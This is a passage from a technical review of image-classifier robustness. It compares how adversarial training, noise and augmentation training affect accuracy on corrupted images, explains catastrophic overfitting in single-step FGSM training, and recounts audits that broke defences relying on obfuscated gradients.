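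Rusak and colleagues used adversarially trained models that other groups had published. Adversarial training had lowered the ResNet-50's clean accuracy to 60.5%, against 75.2% for the ordinary network. The adversarially trained network was also about 10 points worse on corrupted pictures, and its lower clean accuracy may explain much of that gap. Under an attack of ε = 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 scale, it did much better than the ordinary network, scoring 58.5% against 18.1%.

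Two smaller results show that a change in average corruption accuracy can be misleading. Rusak and colleagues also tested an AlexNet trained against universal perturbations, each of which is a single change that fools a network on almost any picture. Its ImageNet-C accuracy was 22.2%, one point above an ordinary AlexNet's, but without the noise corruptions it was 23.1%, nearly a point below the ordinary AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich had earlier reported better corruption accuracy from a defence called adversarial logit pairing. Rusak and colleagues point out that this defence later turned out not to improve adversarial robustness at all, so its gain on corruptions is no evidence that corruption accuracy and adversarial robustness improve together.

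### The size of the attack used in training

Much of the conflict comes from the choice of ε. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different values of ε. Its corruption accuracy was 74.5% with ordinary training, 82.7% with adversarial training at ε = 1/255 and 73.8% at the usual ε = 8/255. Adversarial training can therefore raise corruption accuracy or slightly lower it, depending on ε, which earlier studies had taken from published models without tuning it for corruptions.

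Kireev and colleagues attribute the decline at large ε to the loss of clean accuracy. At 1/255 that loss was small, from 95.1% to 93.3%. Larger attacks reduce clean accuracy more, and corruption accuracy eventually falls with it, so the network that best resists attacks is a poor choice for corrupted pictures.

This does not fully explain Ford and colleagues' result, because their network gained 4.6 points with ε = 8/255. Kireev and colleagues attribute the difference to a different network and training settings. The two averages also cover slightly different corruptions, because Ford and colleagues left out Gaussian noise and frost and included speckle noise and Gaussian blur. Training with ε = 8/255 can therefore raise or lower the average, even on CIFAR-10.

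The training attacks that helped most were far smaller than the corruptions. In Euclidean distance, the best training radius was 0.1, while the strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C moves a picture by 5.3 on average and the strongest fog by 10.2. Resistance to attacks, by contrast, does not extend much beyond the training radius. Kireev and colleagues suggest that the mechanism resembles the one in Ford and colleagues' linear formula, where moving the nearest misclassified picture further away also reduces the average error in noise. They acknowledge that their own case is more complicated because it involves a range of corruptions.

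Kireev and colleagues chose each radius by its score on the test corruptions, which could make the gains look too large. When they repeated the choice on the four extra corruption types, they got the same radii on CIFAR-10. A larger network's corruption accuracy also rose, from 75.6% to 84.8%. The average gap between the ResNet-18's confidence and its actual accuracy on corrupted pictures shrank as well, from 16.6 to 10.8 percentage points.

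The gains nearly vanished on ImageNet-100, a set of full-size photographs from every tenth ImageNet class. Accuracy on the corrupted pictures was 47.5% with ordinary training, 47.7% with the best maximum-norm training and 48.4% with the best Euclidean training. The maximum-norm gain of 0.2 points is too small to mean much, because three runs of a related method on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and 47.7% was the best result from eight radii. The Euclidean gain came from the stronger corruptions. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points at the mildest level and rose by 2.5 points at the most severe.

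Clean accuracy hardly changed in these ImageNet-100 runs (it fell from 86.6% to 86.3% with Euclidean training), so a loss of clean accuracy cannot explain why the gains were small. A well-chosen radius raised corruption accuracy by eight or nine points on small images but by less than one on large ones, and attack size does not explain the difference. Kireev and colleagues did not search for the best radius on the full ImageNet because it would have taken too much computation, so it is unclear how much a smaller radius would reduce the harm that Rusak and colleagues found there.

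### What the average hides

The average gain that Ford and colleagues measured combines large improvements with large losses. Adversarial training raised accuracy on eight of their 15 corruption types and lowered it on the other seven.

| Corruption in CIFAR-10-C | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frosted-glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | +29.1 |
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | +23.5 |
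| Speckle noise | 62.8% | 81.8% | +19.0 |
| Impulse noise | 53.3% | 68.8% | +15.5 |
| Pixelation | 74.0% | 85.3% | +11.3 |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | +8.2 |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3% | 82.1% | +6.8 |
| Zoom blur | 79.9% | 82.8% | +2.9 |
| Snow | 83.3% | 82.6% | −0.7 |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | −0.7 |
| Defocus blur | 85.5% | 83.5% | −2.0 |
| Elastic distortion | 84.8% | 81.8% | −3.0 |
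| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | −6.9 |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | −15.2 |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | −17.7 |
| **Average** | **76.3%** | **80.9%** | **+4.6** |

If frosted-glass blur and the three kinds of noise are left out of the average, the adversarially trained network is about 1.5 points worse than the ordinary one. The overall figure would therefore mislead someone choosing a classifier for a foggy harbour.

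The losses also grow with severity. At the mildest contrast level, the ordinary network scored 94.7% and the adversarially trained one 86.7%, about the same eight-point gap as on clean pictures. At the most severe contrast level, they scored 85.7% and 55.3%, and in the thickest fog, 76.6% and 44.2%. Lower clean accuracy might explain the eight-point gap, but it doesn't explain the gaps of more than 30 points at the highest severity.

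Kireev and colleagues' results by corruption confirm this. The table shows networks trained with different Euclidean attack sizes, where 0 means ordinary training.

| Training radius | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 types | 74.6% | 78.2% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
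| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |

At the radius with the best average, accuracy in Gaussian noise was 36 points higher than with ordinary training, but fog accuracy was 11 points lower and contrast accuracy 13 points lower. Clean accuracy was only 1.5 points lower. Even the smallest radius lowered fog and contrast accuracy, so tuning ε can raise the average but doesn't remove the trade-off between corruptions.

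### An explanation from spatial frequencies

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) explained this pattern in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* using Fourier analysis, which represents a picture as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the picture, as when a sky gets lighter towards the horizon. High-frequency waves alternate between neighbouring pixels and carry fine detail such as fur or grain.

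They first analyzed the corruptions by subtracting each clean picture from its corrupted version, splitting the difference into waves and averaging the strength of each frequency over the test set. Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so it has proportionally more high-frequency content than a photograph. Many kinds of blur mainly remove or alter fine detail. Fog and contrast changes are strongest at low frequencies.

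For contrast, a short calculation shows why. Lowering the contrast pulls every pixel towards the picture's average colour m, by a factor k below 1:

c(x) = m + k(x − m)

The difference from the original picture is then

c(x) − x = −(1 − k)(x − m)

Apart from its average colour, this difference is a faded negative of the picture, so it has the same mix of frequencies, mostly low ones.

Next, Yin and colleagues measured how sensitive each network was to each frequency. They added a single wave to the picture, which they call Fourier-basis noise:

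x′ = x + r · v · U(i, j)

Here U(i, j) is a wave pattern with frequency (i, j) and Euclidean length 1, v sets its strength, and r is randomly +1 or −1. They treated each colour channel separately. On CIFAR-10 they used v = 4 and measured the error rate on 1,000 test pictures for every frequency. A Fourier heat map shows these error rates as colours on a grid, with the lowest frequencies in the centre.

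The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Networks trained adversarially or on Gaussian noise did far better at high frequencies, but the area of low error in the centre of their maps was smaller. Filtered random noise gave the same result. On noise limited to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the other two, but it did much worse on high-frequency noise.

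Yin and colleagues concluded that both training methods make a network rely less on fine detail and more on the coarse layout of the picture. Ordinary networks can get a lot from fine detail. When they trained and tested an ImageNet network on only the high frequencies, it was right about half the time, even though the pictures looked almost blank to a person. Noise and many blurs disturb fine detail, so a network that relies on it less makes fewer mistakes on them. Fog and low contrast disturb the coarse layout, which the robust network relies on more. This would explain why accuracy on severe contrast corruption fell from about 86% to 55% while accuracy on noise rose.

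The best support for this explanation is an experiment that used no attacks. Yin and colleagues trained a network behind a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies from every picture before it reaches the network. Accuracy on frosted-glass blur rose from 56.8% for an ordinary network to 87.7%, while fog accuracy fell from 90.0% to 81.9% and contrast accuracy from 82.3% to 69.2%. The average over all corruptions rose from 77.3% to 83.0%, slightly more than with adversarial training. Removing fine detail was enough to produce much the same gains and losses as adversarial training.

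The explanation works less well for low frequencies. If training on high-frequency noise protects against high-frequency corruptions, then training on low-frequency noise should protect against low-frequency corruptions such as fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise that matched the strength of fog at every frequency. The network became more resistant to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest this happened because photographs have most of their content in low frequencies, so a network can't learn to ignore them as easily as high ones. They did not test this explanation separately.

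The size of the contrast loss also depends on the ordinary network used for comparison. Average contrast accuracy for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks was 92.2% in Ford and colleagues' study, 82.3% in Yin and colleagues' and 76.4% in Kireev and colleagues'. The adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues scored 77.0% in the first two studies, so adversarial training appeared to lower contrast accuracy by 15 points in the first and five in the second. All three studies found a loss.

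Whether a model appears to improve overall can depend on the summary measure. In Yin and colleagues' tests, adversarial training raised average corruption accuracy from 77% to 81%, but it also raised mCE from 100 to 108, which is worse. They computed mCE with their ordinary network as the reference instead of AlexNet. Adversarial training increased the error on brightened pictures from 5.1% to 13.0%, a corruption error of 255, and reduced the error on frosted-glass blur from 43.2% to 19.8%, a corruption error of 46. The error rose by about 8 percentage points on brightness and fell by about 23 on glass blur, but mCE gives more weight to easy corruptions such as brightness.

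### Training on random noise

Adding random noise to the training pictures is simpler than running an attack on each one, but the results have varied almost as much as those for adversarial training. Ford and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every CIFAR-10 training picture, with a standard deviation drawn at random between 0 and an upper limit. With a limit of 0.1, corruption accuracy was 81.2%, about the same as with adversarial training, but with a limit of 0.4 it fell to 74.7%, below the ordinary network. Training with noise also greatly reduced accuracy on the most severe contrast change, from 85.7% for the ordinary network to 19.4% for the one with the limit of 0.1.

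Kireev and colleagues found that corruption accuracy also depends on how many training pictures get noise. On CIFAR-10, their best corruption accuracy was 80.5% when they added noise to every picture and 85.0% when they added it to only half of each batch. Clean accuracy was also slightly higher with noise on half, at 93.2% instead of 92.5%. The difference in corruption accuracy was larger on ImageNet-100, where noise on every picture gave 46.7%, just below ordinary training, and noise on half of them gave 55.2%. However, clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 was lower with noise on half, at 83.8% instead of 86.4%.

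They call the problem σ-overfitting, because the network adapts to one particular noise level σ. When noise was added to every CIFAR-10 picture, the best σ was 0.05, at which nearly all noise has a Euclidean length close to 2.77. The network therefore trained almost entirely on pictures about that far from the originals. Its loss was lowest for test noise of nearly the same strength and rose for weaker noise, even though weaker noise makes a picture easier to recognise. Kireev and colleagues found no such overfitting in adversarial training, where an attack may use any change up to the limit.

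Leaving half the pictures clean fills in part of the missing range, but on ImageNet-100 the loss still peaked at a noise level of about 0.2, well below the level used in training. The scores of 80.5% and 85.0% overstate how well noise training works as a general method, because CIFAR-10-C includes Gaussian noise. Kireev and colleagues mark both results for this reason.

Rusak and colleagues avoided that objection by also reporting accuracy without the noise corruptions. They further trained an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, adding noise of σ = 0.5 to half the pictures. ImageNet-C accuracy rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. On the blur, weather and digital corruptions alone, it rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, a gain roughly half as large. Clean accuracy fell only slightly, from 76.1% to 75.9%.

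They then replaced the Gaussian noise with noise from a second network, which learned during training to produce the noise that most disrupted the classifier's predictions. This second network could not tailor its noise to a particular picture. In its simplest form, it drew the noise for each pixel independently, which made it much weaker than a normal attacker. The classifier trained this way scored 51.1% on ImageNet-C and 47.7% when the noise corruptions were excluded. Its accuracy under the attack with ε = 0.001 rose from 18.1% to 28.6%, well short of the 58.5% from regular adversarial training. Of these networks, the one with the highest accuracy under attack had the lowest accuracy on corrupted pictures.

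### How a file format changed the result

Part of the disagreement about noise training comes from how the test pictures are stored. Researchers can test on ImageNet-C by downloading the published JPEG files or by running the corruption programs themselves and passing the results straight to the network. Ford and colleagues tried both with an Inception v3 network trained on Gaussian noise. At the highest level of Gaussian noise, it scored 57% on pictures corrupted in memory and 10% on the published files. The two sets look almost identical to a person, but saving a noisy picture as a JPEG alters the noise slightly. In one example, the network's answer changed from "space shuttle" with 99% confidence to "submarine" with 52%.

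This changed how much noise training appeared to help. Averaged over all levels of Gaussian noise, it raised accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5% in memory, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the JPEG files. For mild contrast changes, the noise-trained network was 1.7 points worse than the ordinary one in memory but 1.4 points better on the files.

CIFAR-10-C does not have this problem because its files are uncompressed. For ImageNet-C, Rusak and colleagues used the JPEG files, as Hendrycks and Dietterich recommend for reproducibility, while Yin and colleagues applied the corruptions in memory, so their scores are not comparable. Noise training can still help on compressed images, since Rusak and colleagues' ten-point gain was on the JPEG files. But the network that fell from 57% to 10% had learned to handle only one very specific kind of noise, and an invisible change to the images was enough to make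 it fail.

### Mixed augmentations and their resemblance to the test

Other methods train on images altered in various ways. Yin and colleagues removed the brightness and contrast operations from AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image operations that its developers had tuned for clean accuracy. The reduced version still raised average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C to 86% and improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation, reaching 95% on contrast.

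AugMix, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies chains of simple operations to a picture and blends the results. Its full version also penalises the network for inconsistent predictions across versions of the same picture. In Kireev and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, AugMix raised corruption accuracy from 74.6% to 86.6%, and to 88.6% with the consistency penalty. Clean accuracy was 95.0%, almost the same as the ordinary network's 95.1%. Unlike adversarial training, AugMix also gave large gains on ImageNet-100, from 47.5% to 52.3%, and to 59.3% with the penalty.

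AugMix leaves out operations that are part of the test, such as contrast changes, but some of the operations it keeps can have effects similar to the test corruptions. Rusak and colleagues note that posterising, which reduces the number of colours, looks much like JPEG compression. Shifting a picture sideways and blending it with the original produces something close to motion blur.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured how much such resemblances matter. They described each alteration t, whether a training operation or a test corruption, by its average effect on the last hidden layer h of an ordinary network:

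f(t) = average over pictures x of [ h(t(x)) − h(x) ]

They then defined the distance between a training method and a corruption as the smallest gap between the corruption's average effect and any of 100,000 alterations sampled from the training method:

distance = min over sampled a of ‖ f(a) − average over c of f(c) ‖

They used the smallest gap because a few similar training examples are enough to keep the error on a corruption low. When they trained on a mixture of pictures altered with impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training pictures contained it. A typical or average gap would not have reflected this.

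Mintun and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with all 512 combinations of nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, error tended to be lower when the distance was smaller, with a rank correlation above 0.6 (1 means identical order). Brightness was an exception, possibly because the hidden layer doesn't easily capture a single overall property of the picture.

They then built a new test from the ten corruptions most dissimilar to those in ImageNet-C, out of 30 candidates that included warps, sparkles and checkerboard patterns. They chose these corruptions before looking at how any augmentation method performed on them, and set the severities so that both tests were about equally hard for an ordinary network. Patch Gaussian, in the table below, adds noise to square patches of a picture, and DeepAugment distorts pictures inside an image-processing network.

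| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix performed almost equally on ImageNet-C, each with nearly nine points less error than ordinary training. On new corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C, AugMix reduced error by 5.3 points and Patch Gaussian by only 1.1. AugMix's gain also shrank on CIFAR-10, from 15.9 points on the standard corruptions to 11.1 on the dissimilar ones. Part of each gain therefore came from the augmentation's similarity to the test corruptions, but AugMix also helped with dissimilar ones.

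Networks that were robust mainly because of larger training sets or different designs showed no consistent decline on the new test, so it is unlikely that the new corruptions were simply harder. Resemblance between the training images and the ImageNet-C corruptions does not explain every decline, though. Training on pictures repainted in the style of artworks also worked less well on the new corruptions, although those pictures look unlike any corruption in ImageNet-C.

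Mintun and colleagues recommend developing a method on one group of corruption types and testing it on a dissimilar group. The four extra types that Hendrycks and Dietterich provide for tuning are too similar to the main 15 for this purpose. Kireev and colleagues' check on those four types therefore shows that their choice of ε was stable within one family of corruptions, but not that it would suit a new family.

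## Training experiments: when single-step accuracy rises and real robustness vanishes

Training on pictures that resemble the test corruptions can inflate corruption accuracy. This problem is worse for FGSM accuracy, because researchers use the same formula for training and testing. Single-step adversarial training, which uses FGSM to alter the training pictures, takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training, while training with a seven-step PGD attack takes seven or eight times as much. But a network trained on FGSM pictures can have very high accuracy under FGSM and zero accuracy under PGD.

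### Label leaking and misleading gradients

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin et al., 2016) described an early form of this failure. After training on FGSM images, the network correctly labelled 76.6% of clean images and between 86.2% and 88.7% of images altered by FGSM. The attack, which should lower accuracy, raised it by at least 9.6 percentage points.

Kurakin and colleagues named the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute the loss, so the pattern it adds to a picture depends on that label, and a network can learn to recognise the pattern. The effect disappeared with attacks that did not use the true label. They therefore advised against testing robustness with FGSM and recommended single-step attacks that do not use the true label directly.

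*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reported label leaking even when the attack did not have the true labels. It suggested that, for some small values of ε, a step along the gradient lowered the loss instead of raising it. In the same year, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that networks learn to produce misleading gradients during single-step training. They added a random step before the FGSM step, but this did not work reliably. *Fast is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) repeated the method ten times on MNIST and found that accuracy under attack averaged 34.6%, with a standard deviation of 36 points across runs.

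### The training curve

Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) recorded a typical case in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 8/255. For about 13 epochs (passes through the training images), the network was robust to a 10-step PGD attack. Then its PGD accuracy collapsed, while its FGSM accuracy jumped on both training and test images.

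*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a similar run that collapsed around epoch 23. PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while FGSM accuracy rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before the collapse, FGSM had overestimated the network's robustness by only about three points. Someone tracking only FGSM accuracy would have concluded that the network's robustness had suddenly doubled.

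The timing of the collapse depends on the training settings. *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports it around epoch 30 with plain FGSM and around epoch 180 when each attack began from a random point. A short training run can therefore finish before the collapse occurs.

Clean accuracy does not reveal the collapse either. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the network every 100 batches (a batch is the small group of images used for one update). Between the last copy before the collapse and the first one after it, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, while accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%.

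### Why the full step stops working

During the collapse, the loss surface curves within the perturbation limit, so the full step overshoots the peak, as in the earlier example with one pixel value. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli confirmed this by testing shorter steps. In the healthy network, longer steps reduced accuracy more. Soon after the collapse, accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full step length, or 1.6/255, and rose again with longer steps.

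They also restarted training from epoch 12 and tested the network batch by batch, with 196 batches to an epoch:

- Up to batch 140, the network resisted PGD, and longer FGSM steps did more damage than shorter ones.
- Between batches 140 and 392, PGD accuracy fell to zero. Accuracy rose for FGSM steps of every length, to nearly the same level, so the FGSM direction had stopped being useful to an attacker.
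- After batch 392, a new decision boundary formed around the altered pictures, and short FGSM steps became more damaging than long ones.

Once the altered pictures stop causing errors, further training cannot easily restore robustness, because the network is in effect training on clean pictures. That would also explain why its clean accuracy rises.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured the bending with a quantity they call gradient alignment:

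gradient alignment = average over (x, y) and η of cos( ∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η) )

Here η is a random change that shifts each pixel value by an amount between −ε and ε, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. If the loss is linear within the limit, the gradients point the same way and the alignment is 1. If they are nearly at right angles, the alignment is about 0, and the gradient at the original picture poorly predicts the loss nearby. Alignment dropped sharply when their network collapsed. They also produced the collapse in a network with only one convolutional layer, where even one filter could make the loss strongly non-linear.

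Pan measured a related cosine between the direction of the training attack and the direction PGD finds. It fell from 0.82 to 0.00 in the 100 batches around the collapse. In a finer recording, it declined gradually over the preceding 200 to 300 batches. Measurements taken once per epoch would miss this warning.

Robustness can also collapse when a network is trained with a single-step attack other than FGSM. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained a network with one step of DeepFool, which estimates the distance to the decision boundary and moves the picture just past it. PGD accuracy also fell to zero, but over about 30 epochs. The full step still did more damage than a shorter one, but DeepFool's estimate of the distance shrank until its changes to the picture were too small to matter.

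### What starts the collapse

The bent loss surface explains why FGSM fails, but not why training produces such a surface. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, as an early sign of the collapse, the attack lowers the loss on a few training pictures. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features it had shared across several classes. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the FGSM pattern to the trigger in a backdoor attack, a planted signal that a network learns to associate with a particular answer. This comparison is close to the original idea of label leaking.

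Pan instead compared the network's current parameters with a running average of recent ones, which was still robust, and tested networks at points along the straight line between the two. After the collapse, moving along that line from the average to the current parameters removed 69% to 77% of the PGD accuracy but changed the training loss by no more than 7.5%. Training minimises that loss, so almost nothing in training pushed the parameters back. These explanations are compatible, but none yet predicts when a given run will collapse.

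### Random starts and early stopping

Wong and colleagues' main remedy was to begin each attack at a random point η within the limit:

δ = clip( η + α · sign(∇ₓL(x + η)) )

The clipping works as in PGD. Wong and colleagues also tried early stopping, which measures accuracy against five-step PGD on a batch of training images and ends training when that accuracy suddenly drops. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255 against 50-step PGD with ten random starts.

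| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| FGSM, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% | 8 min |
| Random start, α = 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 min |
| Random start, α = 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 min |
| Random start, α = 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 min |

The first and third networks have almost the same clean accuracy, but one has no measured robustness and the other has 44% accuracy under PGD. Early stopping preserves some robustness but leaves the network poorly trained, with clean accuracy 14 points lower. The robustness check must also use a strong enough attack. In one of Pan's runs, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% as the network collapsed, so the collapse would have looked like an improvement in a three-step check.

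Wong and colleagues thought random starts helped because they made the training attacks more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD training attack to change each pixel value by exactly ε in one direction or the other. The resulting network was as robust as one trained with ordinary PGD (50.6% and 50.5%), so variety did not seem to matter. They argued that a random start followed by clipping simply makes the average change smaller, which keeps it in a region where the loss is closer to linear. The typical change per pixel value is

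√( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) )

For ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, this is about 7/255. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and early stopping reached 45.4% accuracy under PGD, nearly the same as the 45.6% with a random start. Plain FGSM with the full step reached 36.4%.

Length cannot be the whole explanation, though. When Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli left out the clipping and used α = ε, the typical change grew from about 0.82ε to 1.15ε, which should have made collapse more likely. Instead, PGD accuracy rose from 43.6% to 47.6%, and the largest ε without a collapse rose from 8/255 to 11/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used clipping and found that the random start raised this limit only from 6/255 to 9/255. At 10/255, PGD accuracy was zero again.

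### GradAlign and later methods

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a term to the training loss that rewards high gradient alignment. It prevented the collapse at larger ε in their experiments, but each update takes much more computation. *SORA* (2026) sorts earlier work into methods that add randomness, methods that add a penalty to the loss, and methods that adapt the step size.

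*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty training methods on the same network, with three runs each and no extra data. The table shows some of its CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.2% | 42.5% | 37.3% | 33 min |
| Random start | 77.7% | 48.3% | 43.1% | 32 min |
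| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 53.1% | 47.8% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 52.9% | 48.0% | 94 min |
| SSAT | 84.8% | 51.5% | 38.3% | 35 min |
| LIET | 80.7% | 56.0% | 50.0% | 43 min |
| NuAT | 81.0% | 54.6% | 50.1% | 49 min |
| Multi-step PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 54.2% | 50.5% | 117 min |

Plain FGSM scores above zero here because Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best against PGD on held-out pictures, so the score mostly reflects the network before its collapse. N-FGSM, from de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), uses stronger random noise and no clipping, and nearly matches GradAlign in a third of the time. LIET, a 2025 method, removes information about the label during training, and NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked pictures. Both come within half a point of multi-step training with less than half the computation.

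SSAT shortens the FGSM step for each picture to the smallest fraction that fools the network. Its accuracy is competitive under 50-step PGD, at 51.5%, but falls to 38.3% under AutoAttack. That is a drop of 13.2 points, compared with four to six for the other methods in the table. Even 50-step PGD can therefore rank single-step methods wrongly.

Other recent results are similar. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) changes the shape of the single step according to how concentrated the gradient is, and reaches 49.6% accuracy under AutoAttack with a noisy start and a consistency term. Pan's 2026 method resets the network to the running average of its parameters whenever PGD accuracy on held-out images drops more than eight points below its best. It averaged 50.45% under AutoAttack over four runs, matching multi-step training in about half the time.

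Four runs without a collapse are too few to show that the problem has gone, since Pan calculates that they are still consistent with a collapse rate of up to 53%. Without the resets, two of his four runs collapsed, producing networks with clean accuracy above 92% but AutoAttack accuracy of about 7.5%. Pan is also first author on both LIET and the benchmark, so an independent comparison would strengthen the ranking.

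Good results on CIFAR-10 do not always carry over to harder data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, NuAT scored 14.4% under AutoAttack, while LIET scored 26.6% and multi-step training with averaging scored 26.9%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has larger images, GradAlign, which is meant to be fast, took about ten hours to train, compared with about eight for multi-step PGD.

### FGSM as a training tool and as a test

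The case for single-step training is strong when the changes to the image are small. On MNIST, Wong and colleagues verified small networks at ε = 0.1 with an exact method, which gives better evidence of robustness than any attack score. The FGSM-trained network was provably robust on 96.8% of test images and the PGD-trained one on 96.7%.

On ImageNet at ε = 2/255, the paper's FGSM-trained network had 43.4% accuracy under PGD after 12 hours of training. A network from "free" adversarial training, which reuses each gradient to update both the picture and the network, had 43.3% after 52 hours. The ImageNet comparison does not include full PGD training. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the paper's best FGSM-trained network was 4.6 points less accurate than the PGD-trained one. Only the later methods closed most of that gap.

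These results don't justify using FGSM as a test, because a test has to find the network's mistakes. A rough approximation can be enough for training, where the attack only has to produce pictures from which the network learns something useful. Wong and colleagues trained with a one-step attack but tested with 50 steps from ten random starts. An FGSM score is especially weak evidence of robustness for a network trained with FGSM, because training may have removed exactly the errors that FGSM can find.

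Running FGSM at several step lengths would take little compute and add a useful check. If accuracy rises or barely changes as the step gets longer, the loss surface is probably bent. Accuracy normally falls with longer steps, but this would not prove robustness, since the DeepFool-trained network still showed that pattern after it had lost its resistance to PGD.

### Does corruption accuracy change too?

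Wong and colleagues, Pan and Yao, and Pan measured clean accuracy and accuracy under attack but not corruption accuracy, so their experiments don't show how corruption accuracy changes during a collapse. Kireev and colleagues used single-step training to improve corruption accuracy, but at ε values well below those where plain FGSM training usually collapses.

A collapse may improve accuracy on some corruptions and reduce it on others, so the average on CIFAR-10-C could rise or fall. A collapsed network trains on effectively clean pictures, so it may come to resemble an ordinary network, which handles fog and low contrast better than an adversarially trained one but does worse on noise. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that after a collapse, the nearest misclassified picture is closer to the clean one. By Ford and colleagues' formula, that would mean more errors in Gaussian noise, but the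 formula assumes a nearly flat boundary, which a collapsed network may not have. Testing a network on each corruption separately, using copies saved just before and just after the collapse, would show the effect and require no new training method.

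## Audits of published defences: when an attack score was wrong

A network that collapsed during single-step training fails when tested with PGD. Other published defences kept high accuracy even under many-step attacks, but their scores were also wrong. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner audited nine papers accepted for the 2018 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed, without mathematical proof, to be robust against an attacker with full access to the network. Seven of the methods relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker. Their new attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly.

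The gradients were useless for three reasons. Some defences used operations, such as rounding, that have no usable derivative. Some made random choices at test time, so a gradient computed for one draw was misleading for the next. Others passed the image through a network repeatedly, which can make gradients vanish or explode.

When a defence lacked usable derivatives, Athalye and colleagues ran the real defence on the picture but computed the gradient through a smooth approximation of it, a technique they call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). When a defence was random, they averaged the gradient over many draws. When it involved a long chain of computation, they either used BPDA again or rewrote the problem in variables whose gradients stayed usable.

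| Defence | Why gradients failed | Claimed accuracy under attack | Accuracy in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | No usable derivative | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | No usable derivative | 80% | 30% |
| Cutting and re-stitching the picture, and similar edits | No usable derivative, randomness | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 32.8% | 0.0% |
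| PixelDefend, which "purifies" the picture first | Long computation | 46% | 9% |

The designers of the random resizing defence had considered an attack over many more random choices but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". The audit's averaged attack did essentially that. The two defences that held up were Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, with 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031 (about 8/255), and a variant whose designers had claimed only 16% at half that ε.

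### Thermometer encoding, step by step

Thermometer encoding, which Buckman and colleagues proposed in 2018, replaces each pixel value x, between 0 and 1, with a row of l zeros and ones:

τ(x)ₖ = 1 if x > k/l, and 0 otherwise

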